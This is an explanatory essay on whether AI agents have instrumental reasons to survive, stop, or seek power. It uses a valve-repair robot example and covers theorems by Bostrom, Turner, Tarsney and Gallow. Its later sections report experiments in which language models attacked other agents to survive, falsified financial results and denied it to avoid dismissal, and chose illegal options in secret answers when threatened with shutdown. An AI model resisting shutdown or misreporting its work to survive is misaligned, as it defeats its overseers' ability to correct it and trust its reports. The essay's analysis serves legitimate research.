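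The deliberate destruction of the Cassini spacecraft is a counterexample to any rule that an instrument for learning should never be destroyed. It is weaker evidence about agents that decide for themselves, because people on Earth chose to destroy Cassini after years of comparing alternatives, and they kept the data and their ability to send another probe. A robot that quickly decided on its own that it should be destroyed would have much less reason to trust that conclusion.

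### Humanity's options

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if humanity is profoundly uncertain about its ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, its ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future accordingly. This gives people a reason to prevent extinction even before they have settled what is good, because survivors could still work that out.

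*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that long and careful reflection is only one possible future, and not the most likely. People who fear that the future may contain vast suffering mostly worry about futures in which things go badly wrong and careful thinkers are not in control. In those futures nobody would use the option well, so survival would preserve little of value. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise judges that the option value of reducing extinction risk is neither clearly positive nor large. This is compatible with Fisher's proof that option value is never negative, because the proof assumes that whoever chooses later will pick the better alternative.

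*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that humanity could lose its options without dying out. A stable global totalitarian regime might never end, and values and institutions might become permanently fixed this century. Bostrom partly anticipates these objections, since he calls for preserving our ability to recognise value and act on it, which requires more than survival. On this reading, his argument supports protecting careful reflection and the power to change course at least as much as it supports preventing extinction.

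## Goals that can never be confirmed as complete

An agent that has nothing left to do gains little by keeping an option open. Suppose the maintenance robot's only task was to clear one valve, the gauge now reads "open", and nobody needs the robot for anything else. The robot still has a reason not to burn out its processor, because the gauge may be wrong and the robot could not go back if the valve is still jammed.

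### The 32 paperclips

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and to correct any mistake. It could then test them repeatedly. Each test is less useful than the one before, but as long as another test has some benefit, the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. A very modest goal could therefore create an unlimited demand for resources.

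Bostrom says this holds only if using the extra resources has no downside that matters to the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility. Retellings often omit these conditions. For example, according to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's later book, an agent that has apparently made ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer that it has than by stopping.

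*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example. An AI that wants only to paint a car red could spend extra energy making sure that the car is red, and more on defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Even an agent that was certain the car was red today would have to guard it tomorrow, so the defences don't depend on doubt. The paperclip agent has no such future task, because it has succeeded if the 32 paperclips exist. It keeps working only because it is not certain that they do.

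### Why doubt never reaches zero

Suppose the robot puts the probability that the valve is open at 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and its gauge is right 99 per cent of the time. In Bayesian updating, each independent reading of "open" multiplies the odds by 99, so after three readings they are about 96 million to 1. No finite number of readings can make the odds infinite, because each multiplies them by a finite amount. The doubt would disappear only if the robot saw something that could not happen with a jammed valve, and no real sensor is that reliable.

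Repeated readings may not bring the doubt close to zero. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the gauge is stuck at "open", the robot's doubt levels off at about one in a million however often it reads the gauge. To reduce the doubt further, it needs a different instrument, which is why endless checking can lead the robot to keep acquiring new instruments.

The same problem arises when the goal is mathematical. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI asked for pi to ten decimal places could keep checking its answer forever, because its calculation may contain an error. But an agent does not need certainty to act. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) describes an agent that estimates, from an unfinished search for a proof, how likely a formula is to be true. The agent compares this estimate with a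 break-even probability and keeps searching only if it expects more benefit from that than from acting at once.

### Why the agent can stop anyway

The robot can use the same method to decide whether to keep checking. Suppose a cleared valve is worth 100 and the robot's doubt starts at 1 per cent, so the expected loss from a missed fault is 1. Each check finds and repairs half of the remaining faults but reduces the payoff by 0.1. The first check halves the expected loss, a gain of 0.5. The second gains 0.25 and the third 0.125. A fourth would gain only 0.0625, which is less than 0.1, so the robot stops after three checks with a doubt of about 0.125 per cent.

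In general, if the goal is worth V, the initial doubt is d and each check repairs a fraction f of the remaining faults, then the nth check gains

V · d · f · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

and the agent should stop when this falls below the cost of a check. The gain shrinks so quickly that even a tiny cost is enough:

| Value of the goal | Cost of each check | Checks before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 3 |
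| 100 | 0.001 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 | Never stops |

An agent whose doubt never reaches zero will therefore operate endlessly only if checking doesn't reduce its utility, as Bostrom's first condition requires. If its utility depends only on paperclips, it may lose nothing by taking over a power station to run one more test, however much this harms everybody else. One commenter on the LessWrong puzzle proposes penalizing the agent for the resources it uses, including those used by any other agents it sets to work. This would end the checking, although the designer still has to set the penalty high enough to reflect the harm to other people.

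The robot knows its initial doubt and how good its checks are. Software testers usually know neither how many bugs a program contains nor how many they have missed. R-bloggers' *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule for them that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. Let f now stand for the cost of testing per day, c for the saving from fixing a bug before release instead of after it, and μ for the rate at which testers find any given bug. They should stop on day t if the number of bugs found so far, k, satisfies

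k ≤ (f/c) · (exp(μt) − 1)/μ

Suppose a day's testing costs 1, an early fix saves 10, and a bug takes ten days to find on average. After 20 days the right-hand side is about 6.4. Testers who have found six bugs should release the program, while those who have found fifteen should continue, because a program that has produced many bugs probably contains more. Those who have found six should expect about 0.94 bugs (6/6.4) to remain, but finding the remaining bugs would cost more than it saved.

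A deadline can also end the checking. Bostrom's agent gains from a test only because it can take corrective action afterwards. If the owner needed the valve open by six o'clock and nothing after that counts, then after six the robot cannot improve its result, and another check is worthless even if it uses no resources. But every other action is then equally worthless to the robot, including destroying itself or taking the pumping station apart, so the designer has to give it a reason to stand still instead.

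### Reaching the goal with probability p

Another proposed fix, considered in the LessWrong puzzle, is to lower the target from "achieve G" to "achieve G with probability p", where p is less than 1. This seems at first to fail as well, because the machine could never be fully certain that it had reached probability p, and would have to check that too, and so on without end.

The solution given with the puzzle is that the agent only has to be p-certain, and does not have to know that it is. Suppose the robot's program checks on every cycle whether its probability for "the valve is open" is above 0.998, and halts if it is. In the example above, it halts after the third check. The program can do this without evaluating whether 0.998 is the right number or whether the comparison worked, just as a thermostat can switch off the heating without evaluating whether its reading is accurate.

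This answers the puzzle, but a threshold is a crude way to decide when to stop, because it doesn't account for the value of the goal or the value lost by checking. A threshold of 0.9999 would make the robot run seven checks instead of three, and the last four would lose 0.4 in value to gain about 0.12. A threshold can also be impossible to reach. If a robot's only gauge may be stuck, and its doubt therefore levels off at one in a million, it would never reach a threshold of 0.9999999.

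Where the designer puts the threshold also matters. If it is a rule in the program, separate from the utility function, the robot still scores outcomes by whether the valve is open, and by that measure the rule sometimes makes it stop too soon. Commenters on the puzzle expect the rule to work for an agent that cannot rewrite itself, but doubt that it would survive in one that can, because such an agent could raise its expected utility by deleting the rule.

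If the designer instead gives the agent utility for being more than p-certain, the agent has no reason to delete the rule, but it gains from confidence whether or not that confidence is justified. It could overwrite the stored probability, much as Ring and Orseau's agents reprogram the delusion box. The regress also comes back, since the agent now has a reason to make sure it really is p-certain.

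*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a related failure in agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The agents received rewards for relieving an internal need, with a provable cap on the total reward. In both tasks, the cap did not stop the agents from relieving the need and ending the episode without solving the task, although solving it was the optimal policy at every setting checked. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the need restored the intended behaviour.

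Today's language-model agents mostly stop according to a rule that isn't part of any utility function. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how 17 widely used software frameworks decide whether an agent should continue. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for example, runs until the model produces output that contains no tool calls, with a cap on the number of turns as a backstop. Neither condition is evidence that the task is finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes two errors: continuing after producing the final answer, and stopping before meeting the requirements.

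*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes taking the decision away from the agent. The agent submits a certificate that the task is complete, and a separate program checks it against the task's requirements and a record of events that the agent cannot alter. This would prevent the robot from burning out its processor merely because it had declared the task done. It would not catch a stuck gauge, because the record would contain the false reading.

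### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that a satisficer's behaviour depends on whether it has reached its target. For instance, foraging animals tend to choose variable food sources when their expected intake is below what they need, and reliable ones when it is above. A satisficing agent seems well suited to finishing a job and stopping.

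Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that this safety is fragile. Armstrong's satisficer has met its goal once its expected utility reaches a set level. If the target is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. A maximiser in the same position would get at least as much expected utility, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. The satisficer could therefore reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser, and if rewriting is easy, this may be the simplest way.

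A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser, she would turn down the nine and take the ten, so her expected total would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets it.

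The example depends on Sally valuing paperclips beyond the ninth. If they were worth nothing to her, she would expect 8.5 either way and have no reason to change. She would then be a maximiser with a capped utility function, like Bostrom's agent, and Armstrong notes that such an agent may count its paperclips obsessively. Armstrong's satisficer has the opposite fault. It would be content with a one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly stop with none.

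Several commenters also object that a satisficer whose present plan already meets its target has no need to become anything else. They are right, and the title of Armstrong's post is therefore too strong. But the agent also has no reason not to change. The definition doesn't specify which of several satisfactory actions it will take, and becoming a maximiser may be one of them. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just make it lazy?* extends the point to building a harder-working AI to do the job. A satisficer could then switch itself off while its helper kept checking paperclips.

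*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) fills the gap in the definition. Its agents aim to keep an expected total within a chosen range, and use separate safety and performance criteria to choose among the policies that do so. If the range has an upper limit, an agent that turned itself into a maximiser could overshoot it and fail. The designer can also use the criteria to rank idling above self-modification, which a target alone does not do.

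Suppose the designer tries to improve the satisficer by requiring it never to let its expected utility fall below the target once it has reached it. Any new observation might lower the estimate, so, as a commenter on Armstrong's post points out, the agent would blind itself or turn itself off. The robot would smash its gauge as soon as the needle reached "open" because it was still uncertain, and it could then no longer find out whether its doubt was justified.

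### Stopping, idling and self-destruction

An agent that stops checking can idle instead of ending itself. An idle agent keeps running and watching but acts only if a fault appears. Idling preserves the ability to repair a missed fault, which is one source of the option value in keeping the agent intact. But idling uses power and space, and an idle robot can still do damage if someone hijacks it or if it responds to a false alarm by forcing a working valve.

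The choice affects how much checking the robot should do first. Suppose an idle robot would notice and repair 70 per cent of missed faults in time. A check then matters only for the other 30 per cent, so the first check gains 0.15 and the second 0.075:

| After the work | Checks at 0.1 each | Expected loss from missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | 3 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
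| Idling | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25, plus upkeep and expected damage |

Idling is better if upkeep and damage total less than 0.175. If they come to 0.01 a day and missed faults show up within ten days, the robot should check once, idle for ten days and then end itself. If missed faults take a month to show up, upkeep and damage total 0.3, and the robot should check three times and then end itself without idling. Idling has no advantage if another robot would repair the fault just as well.

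When a great deal depends on the valve, more checking may not be the answer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on a belief, pay to verify it first, or abstain, and proves when one more verification is a waste. For the robot, acting means ending itself and abstaining means idling. Let its doubt be 1 per cent and idling cost 1, and suppose that an idle robot would repair any fault. The available check is right 90 per cent of the time and repairs nothing:

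| Loss if the robot ends itself with the valve still jammed | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 12 | End without checking, since even a bad result would not justify idling |
| Between 12 and 892 | Check if it is cheap enough, then end after a good result and idle after a bad one |
| Above 892 | Idle without checking, since even a good result would leave too much doubt |

A second independent check would raise the upper limit to about 8,000, so a robot that can run several good checks may still be able to end itself when the stakes are high. If it has only one poor check, it should keep running and leave the valve alone.

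The robot also has options between idling and ending its own existence. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain once it has attached to a rock and no longer needs to process as much information. The robot could likewise scrap the hardware that plans its arm movements and keep the gauge and an alarm. This would save upkeep and remove the risk of a mistaken repair, but it would help with a missed fault only if somebody answered the alarm. Pausing the robot would save nearly as much, and a technician could restart it if the valve turned out to be jammed.

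## Whether survival helps with almost any goal

A robot that still has valves to clear cannot clear them if it burns out its processor. This gives it a simpler reason to protect itself than doubt about a gauge, even if it does not value its own existence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If the same is true of nearly every goal, then nearly every capable agent has a reason to avoid destroying itself.

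### The argument step by step

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive towards what Omohundro calls self-protection. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom made the idea more general. An instrumental value is convergent, in Bostrom's sense, if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. For survival, the argument runs as follows:

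1. Whether the agent's goal is achieved depends partly on what the agent does from now on.
2. If the agent survives, it will choose actions that make its goal more likely.
3. If it is destroyed, it takes no more actions, and nothing else makes up for the loss.
4. Destruction therefore makes the goal less likely.
5. An agent has an instrumental reason, a reason that comes from some further goal, to avoid whatever makes its goal less likely.

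It follows that the agent has an instrumental reason to survive.

The clause "nothing else makes up for the loss" is easy to overlook, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They write that a system that wants paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips if it were destroyed, but that prediction can be false.

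The conclusion also leaves open how strong the reason to survive is. Survival is worth up to 2.69 to the robot with an endless series of jammed valves, but at most 0.73 to a robot with only one valve left. Either robot should give up its survival for something worth more.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize part of the argument. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions and can use resources from one region to change another. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in some region, but could gather resources there without any lasting loss and use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them. They prove that the agent then takes resources from that region under every optimal strategy.

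In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. An agent that doesn't care about one region and wants as many 1s as possible in the others burns all or all but one of the bits in that region, as long as the others start with enough 0s.

These theorems concern resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can represent self-preservation "only crudely", because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. A designer could add a rule that the agent loses every action that has an effect if a certain region, such as the robot's processor, enters a certain state. The robot doesn't care about the processor's state for its own sake, but protects the processor because its other actions depend on it.

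*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown directly, using a small graph that is slightly simplified here. An agent at the starting point can go left, go right or shut down. Going left leads to one place where it can stay forever, and going right leads to two. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. The agent is perfectly patient, so only the reward in its final state matters.

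Suppose that the four final states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. There are 24 possible orders:

| Final state with the highest reward | Number of orders | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Shut down |
| The place on the left | 6 | Go left |
| Either place on the right | 12 | Go right |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 orders. Going right is best twice as often as going left, because it leaves the agent a choice between two places.

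Turner and colleagues prove the general result with a symmetry argument. If a reward function makes shutdown the best final state, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the place on the left produces a function that makes staying on best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so the first kind cannot outnumber the second. In this graph, the same swap also works with either place on the right, which is why the ratio is three to one.

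The ratio grows with the number of places an agent can reach. If there are 1,000 possible final states with different rewards, shutdown is best in only one of every 1,000 ways to order them. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. A player who hits a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

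They also define a measure of how much a state allows an agent to achieve:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 0.5, because the agent must accept whatever reward that state has. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 0.67, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

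Survival gives an agent this advantage only if the agent can choose where it ends up. Suppose that chance decides which of the other three places a surviving agent ends up in. Survival is then worth the average of their rewards, which is higher than the reward for shutdown in only 12 of the 24 orders. So this argument gives an agent no reason to survive as a simpleton. It counts against both capability-destroying and self-destructive actions because both take away the agent's ability to choose.

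It also applies less to shutting down later than to shutting down now. A robot whose ideal outcome is "valve open, robot off" has to stay on until it has cleared the valve, because a robot that has shut down can't reach any other state. Staying on doesn't prevent it from shutting down later.

Turner and colleagues' results have several limits:

- **Patience.** An agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to find the highest one in shutdown as on the left or the right. The result about avoiding shutdown is for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.
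- **Perfect play.** The theorems cover optimal agents that can observe everything in a finite world. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later work extends them to some suboptimal agents and to agents that learn goals of their own.
- **The meaning of "most".** The count treats every rearrangement of the rewards alike. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions. If a designer follows Goldstein and Robinson's proposal and gives an AI the goal of being shut down, it makes no difference that 18 of 24 arrangements would have favoured staying on.

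The proof also doesn't depend on anything specific to death. The same theorem implies that a patient robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, because it could stay in many other places, though it may pass through the centre on its way somewhere else. The robot has to avoid shutdown entirely only because it couldn't leave that state again, so the result applies to any state it can't leave.

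### When survival costs nothing

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general version in which the agent may have any utility function over final outcomes, so rewards need not arrive step by step. Tarsney models ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing the utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out almost nothing except complete indifference.

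Suppose three things can happen at the pumping station: the valve opens, it stays jammed, or the station floods. If the robot is destroyed, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it survives, it can do nothing and leave these probabilities unchanged, or shift 0.1 from any outcome to any other.

| What the robot wants | Utility of open, jammed, flooded | Expected utility if destroyed | Expected utility if it survives |
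|---|---|---|---|
| An open valve | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| A flood | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Any robot that prefers one outcome to another gains from surviving, because survival lets it shift probability from the outcome it likes least to the one it likes most. Tarsney proves that when survival lets an agent shift probability from any outcome to any other, an agent with random preferences will choose survival with probability 1. If survival adds some prospects but doesn't allow every such shift, the agent is still more likely to choose survival than destruction.

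An agent may also take risks to survive. Suppose the robot that wants an open valve can escape destruction only by a method that has a probability p of causing a flood. It should try if 0.75 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.65, so p must be below about 0.13.

All this assumes that a surviving agent could get the same prospects as a destroyed one simply by doing nothing, which Tarsney calls "a modicum of idealization". The assumption fails if the agent's mere presence has effects, as an idle robot's can, or if the self-destructive action accomplishes something. The surge gives the robot a 0.8 chance of an open valve today, which it cannot match by standing still or using the wrench. Self-destruction and survival then each offer prospects that the other does not, and the theorem does not rank them.

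Tarsney proves that no measure of power can fill this gap completely. Suppose that there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

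An agent whose goals are easy to satisfy wants protection from the worst outcome, while one with more demanding goals wants a better chance at the best outcome. Predicting which option an unknown agent will take therefore requires knowing something about how demanding its goals are.

The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects this to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they are already doing well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. Likewise, a robot that can avoid destruction by stepping around a puddle almost certainly should. But whether it should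 fight its owner to avoid being scrapped depends on its chance of winning, what else it would lose, and whether it knows what its goal really is.

### How far the reason extends

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that it is rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the high chance of failure. Likewise, a reason to survive does not determine how much an agent should give up to survive.

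Gallow also assigns probabilities to all the desires an agent could have, and asks which acts those desires would favour. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to choose an act that promotes its survival. For example, an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence will do so as soon as it can.

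This is consistent with the count of 18 in 24 because the two results concern different decisions. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer survival or destruction if each leads to a different fixed outcome. The agent is more likely to prefer survival when survival leads to further choices. Gallow accepts this too, and finds that random desires bias an agent towards acts that leave it more choices later, towards acts that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires it has.

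Gallow distinguishes a bias towards having more choices later from a bias towards survival, although the two may coincide in particular decisions. One objection is that a one-off choice cannot test the thesis, since the point of surviving is to be in a better position afterwards. In an online exchange, Gallow answered that the aim was to prove things about every decision, not about one model, and that the assumption to challenge is the random spread of desires. When an agent is deciding whether to destroy itself, however, the bias towards more choices usually coincides with the bias towards survival, because an agent nearly always has some later choices if it survives and has none if it is destroyed.

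In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) favours judging whether an action promotes a goal by comparing it with another specific action, so that an agent has a reason to do one *rather than* the other. This avoids a problem with defining promotion as making the goal more likely than if the agent did nothing. Under that definition, doing nothing could never promote a goal, even when it is the best thing to do. For example, a job applicant may be sure to be hired unless they pester the employer.

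If the robot's only goal is an open valve and there is no hurry, the surge promotes that goal compared with standing still, because it raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.8. It does not promote the goal compared with using the wrench, which is certain to work. So the robot has an instrumental reason to burn out its processor if the alternative is standing still, and a reason not to if the alternative is using the wrench.

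Sharadin mainly disputes the claim that nearly any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Such an agent may have a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this is dangerous only if those are its only two options. Many goals give it no reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

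An agent often does face a choice between surviving and being destroyed, so the basic argument holds up better for survival than for resources. The difficulty returns when there are several ways to survive. A robot may have a reason to hide from its owner rather than be destroyed, but no reason to hide rather than ask the owner for a repair. Showing that AI systems will disempower humanity also takes much more than the premise that survival is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more broadly that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence, including theorems like Turner and colleagues', supports a version strong enough to show this.

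A different dispute is about whether a rational agent will keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer violates this requirement by failing to pursue it. On this view, the robot would not be instrumentally irrational if it stopped wanting open valves.

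Southan and colleagues' argument is about goals and does not easily extend to survival. A robot that chooses the surge still wants the valve open when it chooses, and may be picking a poor means to that end. Someone could reply that an agent also still has its goals when it decides to rewrite them. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues studied refuse harmful rewrites for this reason. But even if Southan and colleagues are right about goals, an agent that keeps its goal still has a reason to survive for as long as surviving helps it achieve that goal.

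### Copies and successors

The premise that nothing else makes up for the loss fails most clearly when another agent will carry on the work. Suppose that the robot has a 0.9 chance of clearing a valve, and that a second robot with the same goal will also try. If their failures are independent, the first robot's survival adds less the better the second robot is:

| Chance that the second robot succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds | What the first robot's survival adds |
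|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

If a robot has an exact copy, its own survival may not help achieve its goal. If both robots would fail in exactly the same cases, the chance of success is 0.9 whether one or both survive, so the first robot has no instrumental reason to survive if only that valve matters. It does have a reason if there are more valves than one robot can handle.

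Survival can even make an agent less likely to achieve its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals. The less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger one can control the universe. If the pumping station has power for only one robot, and the second robot has a 0.99 chance of success, the first lowers the chance to 0.9 by staying in charge. But the first robot can step aside without destroying itself, by switching off and serving as a spare, unless the second needs its parts.

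A successor may also have a different goal. Suppose there is only a 0.85 chance that the second robot shares the first one's goal, and that it will leave the valve alone if it doesn't. The second robot's chance of clearing the valve then falls to about 0.84, so the first robot should keep the job. A goal that mentions the agent itself has a similar effect. If the first robot's goal is to clear the valve itself, having a perfect copy clear it would not achieve that goal.

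### Goals that call for sacrifice

Now suppose the embankment beside the station is leaking. The robot can stop the leak only by wedging itself into the gap, which will crush it. Stopping the leak would save equipment worth 10, and the robot's future work is worth 2.69, so the robot should try if the chance of success is above about 0.27.

The robot still has an instrumental reason to survive, measured by the figure of 2.69, but its reason to stop the leak is stronger. If it had an exact copy to take over its later work, as in the earlier case, it would have no instrumental reason to survive. It should then try to stop the leak however small the chance of success, as long as losing its body has no other downside.

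An agent's existence can conflict with its goal. The LessWrong Wiki gives the examples of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. Even such an agent may need to survive for a time. Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI has to keep working until it can reach its off-button, and an agent that wants the whole world to use fewer resources might save more by switching off other machines before itself. These exceptions do not refute Bostrom's claim, which is that survival is useful for a wide range of goals and situations, not for all of them.

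### Language models in a survival simulation

Experiments can show how AI systems behave when threatened. But whether it is rational for a system to try to survive depends on its goals and options, which its behaviour alone may not reveal.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a computer model of agents that compete for food. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses two units of energy and staying put uses one, while a food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions describe these rules and the available actions, which include sharing energy and killing other agents to take theirs, but give the agents no goal.

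In one test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test with one extra sentence in the instructions, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and they warned the agent that it would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison.

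| Model | Attacked, normal instructions | Attacked, "game" sentence added | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
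| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives these models survival-oriented habits. The attacks are weak evidence of a general instinct, since five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. GPT-4o attacked less when given the "game" sentence, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its aggression reflects a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model responds to how a situation is worded.

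The samples also appear to be very small. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials. With six trials, the true rate could be from about 36 per cent to nearly 100 if there were five attacks, and up to about 64 per cent if there was one. Even the effect of the "game" sentence is therefore uncertain.

The treasure test comes closest to measuring whether an agent puts survival before its task. However, the models that always obeyed advanced 13 or 14 steps on average on the safe route and only 6.7 on the poisoned route, which suggests that they died before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that refused to enter the poison gave up nothing, because entering would not have completed the task either. GPT-4o's reluctance could therefore be instrumental, since an agent that wanted only the treasure would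 have reason to stay alive if it hoped to find another way. The reluctance could also come from a simple habit of avoiding death. Distinguishing the two would require a poison that kills the agent only after it has delivered the treasure.

### Language models threatened with replacement

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, first tested four language models as financial managers. Each model learned that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, then read five years of a company's accounts and reported the results to the board. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Over five runs per model, all 40 reports on profitable years were accurate, but 31 of the 60 reports on loss-making years showed a false profit. The models also often overwrote the original data, and three of the four denied it when the researchers confronted them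 with evidence.

The pattern is worrying in any kind of accountant, but it is less clear as evidence about survival. Comparing good years with bad ones does not distinguish fear of dismissal from a tendency to report what a board wants to hear.

Lu and colleagues then built a test of 1,000 scenarios from 20 fields of work, ten roles for an AI and five kinds of crisis, such as a more efficient competitor. Each scenario offers a safe choice that may lead to the model being shut down, and a risky one that preserves it by breaking the law or harming people. They asked 20 models for two answers at once: a "superficial thought" to show to users, and an "inner thought" that would guide the model's real actions and that nobody else would see. These are some of the results:

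| Model | Risky choice in the answer for users | Risky choice in the "inner" answer | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking version) | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0% | 67.9% |

The high figures in the middle column depend on asking the model for both a public answer and a secret one, which encourages it to write a character with something to hide. When Lu and colleagues asked three small models for a single answer, the models made the risky choice in only 4.1 to 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 46 per cent in their secret "inner" answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks, and that their two-answer format is effective at making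 responses malicious.

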